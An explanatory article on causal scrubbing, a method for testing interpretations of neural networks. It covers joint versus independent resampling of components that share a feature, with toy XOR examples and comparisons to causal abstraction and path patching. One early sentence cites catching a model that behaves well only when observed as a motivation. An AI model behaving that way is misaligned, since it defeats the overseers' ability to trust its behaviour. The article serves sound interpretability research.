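# Joint or independent resampling of neural network components that an interpretation treats as equivalent

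## How causal scrubbing tests an interpretation by swapping inputs

Engineers choose the training procedure for a neural network, but the network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what such systems do and what people understand of how they do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close that gap by studying the network's internal workings. The result is an interpretation, an understandable account of what particular parts of the network compute and how they combine to produce some behaviour.

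Plausible interpretations of neural networks are easy to produce. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that two popular methods yield convincing interpretations even for untrained networks. These methods are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into candidate features. Anyone who relies on an interpretation, for instance to catch a model that behaves well only when observed, therefore needs stronger evidence for it than its plausibility.

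Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a test of interpretations called *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022. An interpretation implies that some inputs are interchangeable, and the test checks this by swapping them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example that if part of a network only detects whether a number is even, its output on one even number should work as well as its output on another. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at once, wherever the interpretation allows them, and measures how much worse the network performs.

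### The three parts of a hypothesis

To make the swaps mechanically, the tester first has to turn the interpretation into a formal hypothesis, which has three parts.

The model graph, G, represents the network as a graph of computations. Each node is a component, which is any part the tester treats as one unit. A component's activation is its output on a given input. The tester may redraw the graph to suit the interpretation, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output on every input.

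The interpretation graph, I, is simpler, and its nodes are features such as "the first number exceeds 3". A map assigns each feature to the component that supposedly carries it. No two features share a component, and if one feature feeds into another in I, their components must be connected in G.

Redwood Research explains the method with a small example. A model receives three numbers, and each input has a correct label, True or False. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs into the model's answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D takes the OR of their results (true if at least one of them is). The hypothesis also says that C is irrelevant, that the second and third numbers are irrelevant to A, and that the first and third are irrelevant to B.

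The map doesn't specify how a component encodes its feature. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues stress in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that it only pairs nodes with nodes. The test uses only which inputs share a feature's value, so "the first number exceeds 3" and "the first number is 3 or less" pass or fail together because both sort the inputs into the same two groups. The interpretation also doesn't have to solve the task. Where its OR disagrees with the correct label, the hypothesis implies that the model gets that input wrong.

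### One run of the test

The tester begins a run by drawing a reference input at random from the dataset, here (5, 6, 7) with the label True. The tester keeps the label for scoring, then works backwards from the output, replacing activations.

The tester starts with D. The OR is true on the reference input, so the tester draws any input on which the OR is also true. Suppose the draw gives (8, 0, 4). A and B must now match this input rather than the reference input. The first number of (8, 0, 4) exceeds 3, so the tester draws an input for A whose first number also exceeds 3. The second number is 3 or less, so the tester draws an input for B whose second number is also 3 or less. Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take any input in the dataset. The table shows one complete run. Its first two inputs come from Redwood Research, and the rest are made up for illustration.

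| Draw for | Condition | Input drawn | What the run uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | (5, 6, 7), True | the label |
| D | the OR is true | (8, 0, 4) | its values of the features for A and B |
| A | first number above 3 | (9, 2, 1) | the 9 |
| B | second number 3 or less | (1, 3, 5) | the 3 |
| Rest of A's input | none | (2, 7, 6) | the 7 and the 6 |
| Rest of B's input | none | (4, 4, 0) | the 4 and the 0 |
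| C | none | (0, 1, 9) | all three numbers |

The model now runs on the mixture. A receives (9, 7, 6), B receives (4, 3, 0) and C receives (0, 1, 9). If the hypothesis is right, A's check is positive, B's is negative, and D still produces True, which matches the label. None of the three components receives the reference input, (5, 6, 7), on which both checks would be positive. The hypothesis permits this change in B's result because, under it, only the OR of the two checks matters beyond D.

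The tester scores the model's answer with a loss, a number that grows as the answer moves away from the correct label. The tester repeats the procedure many times with fresh draws and averages the losses to get the scrubbed loss.

A wrong hypothesis tends to raise the loss. Suppose the numbers are independent and equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 9, the label is always the true OR, and the model is always correct. Suppose also that C does the job the hypothesis assigns to A, while A does nothing. The test then feeds C a random input. When the label is False (16% of inputs), C's random first number exceeds 3 six times in ten, and the model wrongly answers True. When the draw for D is an input on which only the first number exceeds 3 (24% of draws), C's random first number is 3 or less four times in ten, and the model wrongly answers False. Together, these errors raise the error rate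 from zero to about 19%.

In an ordinary ablation test, researchers either remove the parts that are important under an interpretation and check that performance suffers, or remove the irrelevant parts and check that it does not. Causal scrubbing replaces activations in both kinds of part in the same run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which restates the method formally, notes that the method intervenes on every connection in the network. Where a component supposedly carries a feature, the replacement activation has to come from an input with the same value of that feature, so the method can test what the component computes as well as whether it matters. If no other input in the dataset shares the reference input's value of the feature, there is nothing to swap in and the claim goes untested.

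### A separate copy of the input for every path

In the run above, the first number was 9 where A read it, 4 where B read it and 0 where C read it. An ordinary model accepts only one value for that number in each run, so the tester rewrites it as a treeified model, in which each path from input to output has its own copy of the input.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show the rewriting on a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to what it received:

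G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own number produces the treeified version:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. Suppose the hypothesis is that f₀ affects the output directly but f₁ does not use f₀'s output. To test this, the tester changes x₃ and leaves the other three inputs alone. Replacing f₀'s activation in the original network could not test this claim, because that would also change f₀'s direct contribution.

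In a treeified model, replacing a component's activation amounts to replacing every copy of the input that feeds into it. The test is therefore defined by which input each copy receives and which copies must receive the same one.

Causal scrubbing can require a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths through a branching graph grows exponentially and each path needs part of a pass through the model. Redwood Research's algorithm follows one path at a time instead of building the full tree, but it still has to visit the paths.

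### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Researchers had long tested components by ablating them. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset. Causal scrubbing instead uses resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with the same component's activation on another input from the dataset.

Calling a component C irrelevant means that its activation carries none of the information about the particular input that the behaviour needs. The model might still fail if C's output were set to zero, because later components may well have adapted to its usual range. Resampling keeps C's activation within that range but breaks its connection with the current input, so it tests the claim almost directly.

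The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to the older methods, which replace a component's output with zero or its average. The first is that the component may never produce either value, so the rest of the model receives an input it would not normally get. The second, which follows from the first, is that the effect on the loss can be arbitrary. Suppose a model overestimates a quantity whenever some irrelevant component is exactly at its average. Mean ablation would then make the component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, but would improve the score on data where it guesses too low.

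The third objection is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. The appendix gives the example of a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally uses components M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling instead gives M2 an active but misleading output, which doesn't trigger the fallback, so the loss rises as it should. The appendix describes the case as somewhat unrealistic.

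These are good arguments for using resampling to test this particular claim, but the other methods are still useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat resampled, averaged and zeroed inputs as different experiments, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that affect the outcome but that researchers often leave implicit. Resampling also has a limitation. Each component produces its replacement activation on some input, but no single input may produce the whole combination. When A's activation comes from one input and B's from another, resampling removes any relationship between them beyond what the hypothesis specifies.

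### From the loss to a score

A scrubbed loss of 0.9 means little by itself, so Redwood Research rescales it using the loss of the intact model and a baseline loss. The baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the model's answers, which makes the labels unrelated to the answers.

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

If the original loss is 0.1, the baseline loss is 4.1 and the scrubbed loss is 0.9, the loss recovered is (4.1 − 0.9) / (4.1 − 0.1), or 80%. The result is negative when scrubbing raises the loss more than shuffling the labels does, and it exceeds 100% when the scrubbed model has a lower loss than the original. Redwood Research's first hypothesis about induction heads (components that help a language model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text) recovered 35% of the loss, and a refined version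 recovered 86%.

These percentages overstate how good the hypothesis is when the baseline loss is very high. A confident model has a high loss on each wrong answer, so shuffling the labels produces a very high baseline, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a poor hypothesis can then score near 100%. The invented figures above have this problem. On a task with two possible answers, a model that ignored its input and gave each answer a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, lower than the scrubbed model's 0.9, and would score about 85%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using a uniform guess as the baseline instead, or a guess based on how common each answer is.

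A hypothesis can also get a high score by allowing no swaps that could lower it. Under the hypothesis that everything in the model matters, no swap is allowed, so the loss recovered is 100% whatever the model does. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing how many swaps the hypothesis allowed and of what kind.

Even a specific hypothesis can be false and still score perfectly, because the test compares averages. In the earlier example with numbers from 0 to 9, if A really checks whether the first number exceeds 6, while the label still depends on whether it exceeds 3, the intact model errs on 12% of inputs, those with a first number of 4, 5 or 6 and a second number of 3 or less. Scrubbing under the false hypothesis changes which inputs have errors but not how many, so the score is 100%. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, mentions more generally that causal scrubbing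 can misidentify features that are correlated with one another.

Some months later, one of the method's authors wrote in a comment under the post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. He described the test as measuring how well the model would perform if it relied on no correlations in the input except those named in the explanation, and that description is still the most useful one for what follows.

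### Two components, one feature

In a slight variation of the example, the model has two components, A₁ and A₂, in place of A. According to the hypothesis, both carry the feature "the first number exceeds 3". The tester works back from the output as before, draws (8, 0, 4) for D, and then needs activations for A₁ and A₂ from inputs whose first number exceeds 3.

The tester can draw one input for both components, so that A₁ and A₂ each take their activation from (9, 2, 1), or draw separately, so that A₁ takes its activation from (9, 2, 1) and A₂ from (4, 8, 8). Every draw satisfies the condition, and the method allows either procedure, depending on whether the tester merges the two components in G or duplicates the feature in I. If the two activations depend only on the feature, both procedures give the same results. If the activations also vary with the size of the number, the scrubbed loss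 may differ, because the single draw gives both components an activation from a 9, while the separate draws pair a 9 with a 4.

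## Stating whether components share a feature together or separately

An interpretation in ordinary English rarely specifies whether the tester should make one draw or two. "A₁ and A₂ detect whether the first number exceeds 3" could mean that each component detects this or that they detect it together. The formal hypothesis has to specify which, because the map pairs each feature in the interpretation graph I with exactly one component in the model graph G. One feature can't be paired with two components, so the tester has to redraw one of the graphs.

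### Merging the components or duplicating the feature

Redwood Research lists two ways to state this. The tester can merge the components into a single node of G, whose activation is the pair (A₁, A₂). Alternatively, the tester can duplicate the feature in I, giving I two nodes that both mean "the first number exceeds 3", and map one to A₁ and the other to A₂. Neither change affects what G or I outputs on any input.

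When the algorithm needs activations for the components that feed into a node, it draws a new agreeing input separately for each component that carries a feature. If I has two copies of the feature, the algorithm makes two draws, which is independent resampling. If G has one merged component, the algorithm makes one draw and uses that input for both activations, which is joint resampling.

Merging A₁ and A₂ guarantees that their activations come from the same input only if the hypothesis includes nothing further upstream. Suppose the interpretation I also contains one feature that feeds into A₁'s half of the merged component and another that feeds into A₂'s half. The algorithm then draws a new input for each feature, so A₁ and A₂ run on different inputs. To make both activations come from one input all the way back, a tester has to merge the upstream components too.

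With more than two components, the tester can also resample some together and others separately. Three components can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two.

A tester can also make this choice without noticing, through how they write G. If G represents the output of an attention layer as one node, the whole layer gets one draw. If G represents it as a sum with one term per attention head, each head can get its own draw. Redwood Research also splits single activations. To test whether a particular subspace of an activation contains the feature, it writes the activation as its projection onto that subspace plus a remainder, and maps the feature only to the projection. The remainder can then come from any input in the dataset, so the two parts of one activation may come from different inputs. Everything inside a component is resampled together,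 so the size of a component is part of the hypothesis.

### What the two versions preserve

Let a and b be the activations of two components and F the feature they supposedly share. Once the value of F is fixed, the two procedures draw the pair of activations from these distributions:

joint: p(a, b | F)

independent: p(a | F) × p(b | F)

Here p(a, b | F) is how often a and b occur together among the inputs with that value of F, and p(a | F) is how often a occurs among them, whatever b is.

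Each component on its own has the same distribution under both procedures. Summing either expression over all values of b gives p(a | F), so nobody can tell from a's activations alone which procedure the tester used. Both procedures also preserve any correlation between a and b that comes from F. If both activations tend to be large when F is true, they still tend to be large together after independent draws, because both draws must match the same value of F.

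Independent draws remove the remaining correlation, which is the dependence between a and b that persists once F is fixed. Its size is the conditional mutual information (written MI here, since I already stands for the interpretation graph):

MI(a; b | F) = H(a | F) + H(b | F) − H(a, b | F)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The conditional mutual information is the number of bits of information that a provides about b when F is already known. When it is zero, the two distributions are identical, so it makes no difference whether the components are resampled jointly or independently.

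Suppose that A₁ and A₂ both output the first number, which is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 9. When the number exceeds 3, it has six possible values, so independent draws give A₁ and A₂ the same value only one time in six, while a joint draw always does. The mutual information between them is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, when the number exceeds 3, and 2 bits when it doesn't. Independent draws reduce it to zero, but whether the loss changes depends on what D does with the activations. If D only checks whether each one exceeds 3, the loss stays the same. If D subtracts one from the other, the result is zero in a normal run but usually nonzero under independent draws. The mutual information therefore measures how much the tester's choice changes the activations, but not how much it changes the score.

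The joint version is the claim that a and b together carry F, and that nothing else about the pair matters to the behaviour. It is not a claim about either component alone. The independent version is the claim that a carries F, that b carries F, and that the model uses nothing else the two have in common. Two components that read the same text will usually share more than one feature, so the independent test can fail even when each component carries F, because the model also uses something else they share.

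### An example in which both choices can mislead

The two claims differ completely in a small invented model. Each input is two random bits, s and k, and the correct label is s. One component computes a = s XOR k, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The other component copies k, so b = k. The model outputs a XOR b, which always equals s, so the model is always right.

The bit k works like an encryption key. The first component holds s in encrypted form, and the second holds the key. The activations a and b together determine s, but neither alone gives any information about it, since each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of s.

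Now suppose the tester matches the draws on s, and that s is 1 on the reference input. Two inputs agree with it, one with k = 0 and one with k = 1. This gives four ways to fill the two components:

| Input for a | Input for b | a | b | Output | Possible in a joint draw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | k = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (right) | yes |
| k = 1 | k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (right) | yes |
| k = 0 | k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | no |
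| k = 1 | k = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | no |

Joint draws produce only the pairs in the top two rows, and the model is always right. Independent draws produce all four rows equally often, and the model is right half the time. The results are the same when s is 0. Loss recovered is 100% for joint draws. It is 0% for independent draws, because shuffling the labels also leaves the model right half the time. Removing one bit of mutual information is therefore enough to lower the score from the intact model's to the baseline's.

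If a tester wrongly believes that each component carries s but merges the components, the hypothesis still scores 100%. Another tester correctly believes that the components carry s together, but duplicates the feature in I and gets 0%. In both cases, the algorithm correctly scores the formal hypothesis, which differs from what the tester believes.

The 100% is also much weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that is always right would pass this test, whatever happened inside it. The merged component includes everything that reaches the output, and the feature is the label itself, so resampling substitutes another input with the same label, which produces the same answer. Merging can thus reduce a hypothesis about a network's internals to one about its inputs and outputs. Redwood Research prefers more specific interpretations, other things being equal. It doesn't try to define specificity,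 but its example of a more specific interpretation is one that spreads a computation over three nodes instead of one. Joint draws can still expose some errors here. Testing the false claim that the two components together carry k, for instance, gives only 50% accuracy, since inputs with the same k can have either value of s.

A better hypothesis for this model than either of those two is that a carries the feature "s XOR k", b carries the feature "k", and the output is the XOR of the two. To test this, the tester first draws an input with the right value of s for the output, then separately draws an input for a that matches it on s XOR k and an input for b that matches it on k. The model's output is correct every time, even though the draws for a and b are independent. This hypothesis also explains how the pair carries s, which the merged version does not. If a hypothesis fails with separate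 draws and passes after a merge, the tester has learned that the model uses some relationship between the components, and may want to look for the features behind it before settling for the merge.

### Why unmentioned correlations disappear

Two results in the Redwood Research appendix establish exactly which correlations survive scrubbing. Both concern the treeified model.

The first result, Lemma 1, is that the feature values entering each node of the treeified interpretation graph have the same joint distribution during scrubbing as they would if the whole graph ran on a single input drawn at random from the dataset. The proof works backwards from the output, starting with a reference input drawn at random from the dataset. For the next node, the tester draws at random from the inputs that share the relevant feature value with the reference input. Each feature value therefore appears as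 often as it does in the dataset, and all inputs with the same value are equally likely, so the new input is also a random draw from the dataset. The same argument applies at every further step.

The values entering a node all come from the one input drawn for that node, so they always form a combination that occurs in real data. In the example with three numbers, A's and B's conditions both came from (8, 0, 4), the input drawn for D. When the tester duplicates a feature, both copies get their value from the same input and therefore always agree. Lemma 1 thus preserves the correlations between features in I, but no other properties of the activations.

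Theorem 2 covers what is left. Many distributions over the copies of the input would satisfy Lemma 1, and causal scrubbing samples from the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random of them. To prove this, Redwood Research again works back from the output, one node at a time. Let x be the values entering a node, y the value it outputs, and z the values in the rest of the tree that the argument has reached so far. Since y depends only on x,

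H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − MI(x; z | y)

Lemma 1 fixes H(x) and H(y), and the earlier steps have already maximised H(y, z), so only the last term is left to minimise. This term is the information that x and z share once y is known, and it can't be negative. Drawing a fresh input for the node, matched only on y, makes it zero. If the number of possible inputs is finite, no other distribution reaches the same maximum.

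Merging two components adds a constraint to this problem. The copies of the input that feed a and b must now be identical, whereas with a duplicated feature they only need to have the same value of F. The algorithm still picks the most random distribution, but from a smaller set.

The appendix also gives the total entropy of the scrubbed inputs as the entropy of I's output plus the information that each node of I discards. In the XOR example, the output s has one bit of entropy. A node that computes s from the input receives two bits, s and k, and discards k. With merged components there is one such node, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as the entropy of an ordinary input. With a duplicated feature there are two such nodes, each discarding k, so the total is 3 bits. The extra bit is the second, unrelated value of k, which makes the model fail.

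The most random test is not necessarily the hardest to pass. The XOR model depended on the correlation that was broken, but breaking a correlation can also improve a model's performance, for example when errors that used to add up start to cancel.

### More swaps allowed, but different swaps drawn

Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to an "intervention blacklist", meaning that the tester may make any swap the hypothesis doesn't forbid. A hypothesis that merges a and b also forbids any swap that takes their activations from two different inputs.

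If n inputs in the dataset share the reference input's value of F, joint resampling allows n pairs of inputs. Independent resampling allows n × n pairs, including all n of the joint ones, because the two draws may pick the same input. Suppose the dataset contains every combination of three numbers from 0 to 9 exactly once. Of its 1,000 inputs, 600 have a first number above 3. When the reference input is one of these, joint resampling allows 600 pairs and independent resampling allows 360,000.

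Redwood Research says that independent resampling makes a hypothesis more specific because it allows more swaps. The passage is about irrelevant components, but the same reasoning applies to components that share a feature. A hypothesis that allows more swaps makes more predictions, so it has more ways to be wrong. If every swap allowed under independent resampling leaves the behaviour unchanged, then so does every swap allowed under joint resampling.

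This rule doesn't hold for the scores, because the tester draws pairs at random and averages the loss. The allowed swaps include the joint pairs, in which both components get the same input, but all 360,000 pairs are equally likely, so an independent draw produces a joint pair only once in 600 runs on average. If a third component also needs its own draw, all three inputs match only once in 360,000 runs.

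This difference is hard to see in the XOR example because only two inputs share each value of s. Half of all independent draws pick the same input twice, and the model is right in exactly those cases. The difference is clearer in a larger version of the model. Let s and k be numbers from 0 to 99, let a be the last two digits of s + k, and let b be k. The model subtracts b from a and adds 100 if the result is negative, so it always recovers s. Now 100 inputs share each value of s, so independent draws give only 1% accuracy, while joint draws still give 100%.

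A small dataset, or a feature value that few inputs share, therefore makes the two procedures look more alike than they are. If only three inputs share a value of F, a third of the independent draws for a pair of components take both from the same input, just as a joint draw would. If only one input has that value, the two procedures are identical.

A good average score can also hide failures on unmixed pairs, which are the only pairs that occur when the model runs normally. In an independent test with 600 agreeing inputs, about 599 in every 600 runs use a mixed pair, so the model could do badly on every unmixed pair with little effect on the score. To measure performance on unmixed pairs, a tester has to draw them deliberately, for instance by letting a critic of the hypothesis request joint draws.

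### How related methods handle the same choice

In the theory set out in *Causal Abstraction*, the researcher groups the network's components before testing. An alignment gives each feature its own group of components, with no overlap between groups, and puts any leftover components in a separate group. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention by running the network on a base input with one or more groups set to the values they have on other inputs, called sources. The researcher makes the corresponding change to the features in the interpretation and checks whether the network and the interpretation give the same output.

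In an interchange intervention, all components aligned with the same feature take their values from one source input, as in joint resampling. Components aligned with different features can have different sources. A source doesn't have to agree with the base input on anything, so an interchange intervention, unlike a swap in causal scrubbing, can change the feature. The output should then change in the way the interpretation predicts.

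The paper illustrates this with a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. Four neurons in its first hidden layer carry the feature "the first pair is equal", and another four carry "the second pair is equal". With three possible shapes, there are 81 possible inputs. Choosing one base input and a source input for each group gives 81³, or 531,441, possible interventions on both groups at once, and the network's output matches the interpretation on all of them.

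It would fail if each neuron had its own source. The network represents each shape by two numbers. Each of the four neurons in a group responds to a difference between the two shapes in one of these numbers and in one direction, so it is zero for half of all unequal pairs. The four neurons are never all zero for an unequal pair, because the shapes differ in both numbers. But if the tester drew four unequal pairs independently and took one neuron's activation from each, all four would be zero one time in sixteen, which is the pattern the network produces for an equal pair. Only the group as a whole carries the feature here, so one source per group is the right choice.

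Causal abstraction also avoids the wrong verdict that joint draws allowed in the XOR example. To translate a group's activations into a feature value, the researcher finds an input that produces those activations and takes the feature's value on that input. The alignment is valid only if all inputs that produce the same activations have the same feature value. Suppose the researcher aligns a alone with s. The activation a = 1 occurs with s = 1 when k = 0 and with s = 0 when k = 1, so it doesn't determine s, and the claim that each component carries s fails. The pair (a, b) meets this condition because each of its four combinations of values occurs with only one value of s.

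Causal abstraction also interprets the mixed pairs differently. With s = 1 on the reference input, independent draws sometimes produced a = 1 and b = 1. The model then answered 0, which causal scrubbing counted as an error. But the network produces this same pair when s = 0 and k = 1, so under causal abstraction the pair represents s = 0, and 0 is the correct answer. Some mixed pairs have no feature value under causal abstraction because no input produces them. For example, if A₁ and A₂ both output the first number, no input makes A₁ output 9 and A₂ output 4.

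*Causal Abstraction* also contains its own version of the causal scrubbing algorithm, which uses independent resampling instead. This version maps components to features, so two components can share a feature without any redrawing of the graphs. The algorithm then goes through the components one by one and draws a new agreeing input for each. Someone who tests the same informal claim with both of the paper's procedures will therefore switch from joint to independent draws without having decided to. If the results disagree, this switch is one of the first things to check.

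Locally consistent abstractions, another way of testing interpretations, allow either joint or independent sampling. The method checks one step of the computation at a time, using an explicit translation from each component's activation to a feature value, which the tester can learn from data. For each component, running the network's step and then translating the result should give the same value as translating the incoming activations and then running the interpretation's step. The incoming activations can all come from one input, or each can come from its own. In the XOR example, with either kind of sampling, the method rejects the claim that a and b each carry s, because it also checks a and b themselves, and no translation of a alone gives the right value of s more than half the time.

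Separate draws in a test of a locally consistent abstraction differ from those in causal scrubbing because the inputs don't have to agree on any feature. This can reveal a mistake that causal scrubbing misses. Suppose A₁ and A₂ each correctly output whether the first number exceeds 3, and D outputs True only if both outputs are positive, while under the interpretation one positive output is enough. A₁ and A₂ have the same output on any single input, so the two rules give the same answer. Causal scrubbing always matches both components to the same value of the feature, so the interpretation passes whether the draws are joint or independent. If the tester of a locally consistent abstraction draws the two inputs separately and without conditions, one output is positive and the other negative in 48% of draws, and the network and the interpretation disagree in all of these.

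## Choosing inputs for irrelevant components and for copies of one component

When several components are irrelevant under a hypothesis, the tester must again choose whether to use one replacement input for all of them or a separate one for each. These inputs don't have to match on any feature, so drawing them separately removes every correlation between the components.

### One, two or four inputs

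Redwood Research discusses a hypothesis with four irrelevant activations, R, S, X and Y. R and S feed into a component V, X and Y feed into a component Z, and V and Z both carry features. The tester can take the four activations from one input, from two (one for R and S, the other for X and Y) or from four. Redwood Research considers all three options reasonable and says they test subtly different hypotheses.

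If all four activations come from one input, they always form a combination that occurs in the dataset. The hypothesis is then that the behaviour doesn't need any of the information the four activations carry about the current input, although the model may depend on how they relate to one another. With two inputs, one for R and S and one for X and Y, V may depend on how R relates to S, and Z on how X relates to Y, but nothing may depend on whether the two pairs come from the same input. With four inputs, the hypothesis is that no relationship among the four matters.

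An invented model shows the difference. Every input contains an integer m, drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, that is unrelated to the label. R, S, X and Y all output m. V also receives a useful value v from elsewhere, Z receives a useful value z, and V − Z must equal v − z. The table describes two versions of the model and shows how often V − Z is right if the test leaves v and z unchanged.

| V computes | Z computes | One input | Two inputs | Four inputs |
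|---|---|---|---|---|
| v + R − S | z + X − Y | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| v + R + S | z + X + Y | 100% | 10% | 6.7% |

In a normal run, m always cancels. It cancels within V and within Z in the first version, and between V and Z in the second. The four activations are irrelevant as a group in both versions, but they are not individually irrelevant in either. In the first version, each pair is also irrelevant independently of the other pair.

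### The default: one draw for each receiving component

Redwood Research's published algorithm uses two inputs in this case. Whenever it reaches a component that carries a feature, it draws one random input for all the irrelevant components that feed directly into that component. R and S therefore share one input, and X and Y share another. The algorithm runs the original model on each input with no further replacements, so every irrelevant activation is one the model produces.

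Redwood Research uses one sampled input for several components mainly because separate samples would make the result depend on how the tester divides the graph into nodes, for instance whether an attention layer is one node or one node per head. By default, all the heads that feed into the same component share a sample, so both graphs give the same test.

The problem can be much worse than in this example. Suppose an irrelevant component outputs c. The tester may replace it with two nodes, one that outputs c + 100m and one that outputs −100m, because their sum is still c on every input. If the two nodes take their activations from different inputs, the 100m terms no longer cancel, and the sum can be wrong by as much as 900. A tester could make almost any irrelevant component look important this way. Sampling every irrelevant node separately is therefore not a definite test until someone has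 specified the graph.

Under the default, the result still depends on how the tester divides up the components that carry features, but that division is already part of the hypothesis. For example, if the tester merges V and Z into one node, all four irrelevant activations feed into that node and share one draw.

Redwood Research also wants the inputs to the treeified model to be "somewhat reasonable", meaning that they should keep some of their usual correlations, but says it isn't sure which correlations matter. If all irrelevant nodes had separate draws, testers would immediately have to add claims about which ones belong together to avoid a very high loss. Sharing one draw within each receiving component saves them this work. But that convenience is no reason to think that the correlations within a receiving component are the ones the model needs.

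Redwood Research gives another reason for separate draws. It imagines a contest in which one side proposes a hypothesis and the other adds restrictions to it. Either side should be able to request that certain terms share an input. This only makes sense if the terms start with separate inputs, so the default doesn't use one input for the whole model. In the parenthesis study, the researchers departed from the default to make the correlations between inputs easier to reason about.

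### One draw for the whole model

Path patching, a simpler form of causal scrubbing from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses one counterfactual input per run for all the irrelevant paths and the reference input for the paths that matter. It tests which paths matter without identifying the features they carry. The search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* likewise takes all its irrelevant activations from a single second input.

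Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give four reasons for giving irrelevant components the same input. One is that with separate inputs, the result can depend on how the graph is drawn. If a tester splits an irrelevant node into several nodes that add up to it, the new nodes are guaranteed to remain irrelevant as a group only if they share an input.

They also consider the case where three components all compute the same function f, and V takes the mean of their outputs. If the components share one counterfactual input, V outputs the value of f on that input, as it might in a normal run. If each component gets a separate input, V outputs the mean of three possibly different values, which may cause unusual behaviour later in the network. For instance, if f is equally likely to be 0 or 1, V outputs 1/3 or 2/3 in three runs out of four, and it never outputs these values in a normal run.

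Two paths can also cancel, as when one carries x directly to the output and the other passes through a component f₀ that outputs roughly −x. Replacing the input to only one path changes the output, but replacing both with the same input hardly changes it, because the two contributions still cancel. Using the same input also saves computing time, since the program can calculate f₀'s output on the counterfactual input once and reuse it for every path that needs it.

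Redwood Research's default also gives the first three benefits when the components feed into the same node, but not when they feed into different nodes, as in the second version of the model with R, S, X and Y.

The argument from cancelling paths is the most debatable. Leaving both paths out is reasonable for someone who wants the shortest list of paths that accounts for the output, but it hides a component that erases a signal, which matters for understanding how the network works. The cancellation may also fail on other data, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restrict their claim to the dataset they test.

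### Giving irrelevant components a constant feature

The tester can give every component in the model graph G a counterpart in the interpretation graph I. This makes the choice of inputs part of the hypothesis instead of leaving it to a rule in the algorithm.

Redwood Research shows how to do this for the default. The tester merges X and Y into one node, and also merges the components upstream of them, T and U, so that a single path leads from the input to the merged node. The tester does the same with R and S. For each of these new nodes, the tester then adds a node to I whose feature has the same value on every input. No other feature in I depends on these constant features.

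A constant has the same value on every input, so any input in the dataset is an agreeing input. The algorithm can now treat irrelevant components like all the others, and the graphs show which of them share a draw. To sample X and Y separately, the tester keeps them as two nodes, each with its own constant feature. The rewriting makes the choice between joint and separate sampling explicit, but it doesn't help the tester decide which is right.

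Stating the one-input version is harder. Merging R, S, X and Y into a single node isn't enough, because the node would feed into both V and Z, so the algorithm would reach it twice and draw a new input each time. The tester could merge V and Z as well, but this would also change how the test treats their features. A simpler method is to fix one replacement input for the whole run and use it wherever the hypothesis allows any input.

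### Copies of one component

The merged node would get two inputs because the treeified model has a separate copy of it for each path. The same is true of components that carry features. Take a small network in which A is the input, B reads A, C reads both A and B, and D reads B and C and produces the output. Three paths lead from A to D: A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D. The treeified model therefore has three copies of the input and two copies of B:

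G_T(x₁, x₂, x₃) = D(B(x₁), C(B(x₂), x₃))

In the original network, a tester can replace B's activation with one from a second input and C's with one from a third. The first input then has no effect on the output, because D reads only B and C. The treeified model's output depends on three inputs at once, which no set of such replacements can reproduce in the original network.

The two copies of B have identical activations in every normal run, so giving them different inputs breaks a perfect correlation. Under causal scrubbing, the copies may even carry different values of the feature.

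Suppose that B carries "the first number exceeds 3" and C carries "at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3". The tester draws (8, 0, 4) for D, so the copy of B that feeds into D must get an input whose first number exceeds 3. C must get an input on which at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, and the tester happens to draw (1, 9, 5). The copy of B that feeds into C must match (1, 9, 5), so it gets an input whose first number is 3 or less. The two copies of B therefore carry opposite values, true for the copy that feeds into D and false for the copy that feeds into C.

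The hypothesis allows this because, in I, D uses only the final values of the two features. If D also compares B's activation with some trace of it in C's output, the loss may rise. The tester can prevent the disagreement by merging B and C into one node, but then the test no longer checks whether C uses B's feature.

Redwood Research recommends duplicating a component when different paths use its output in different ways, so that each copy can carry its own feature.

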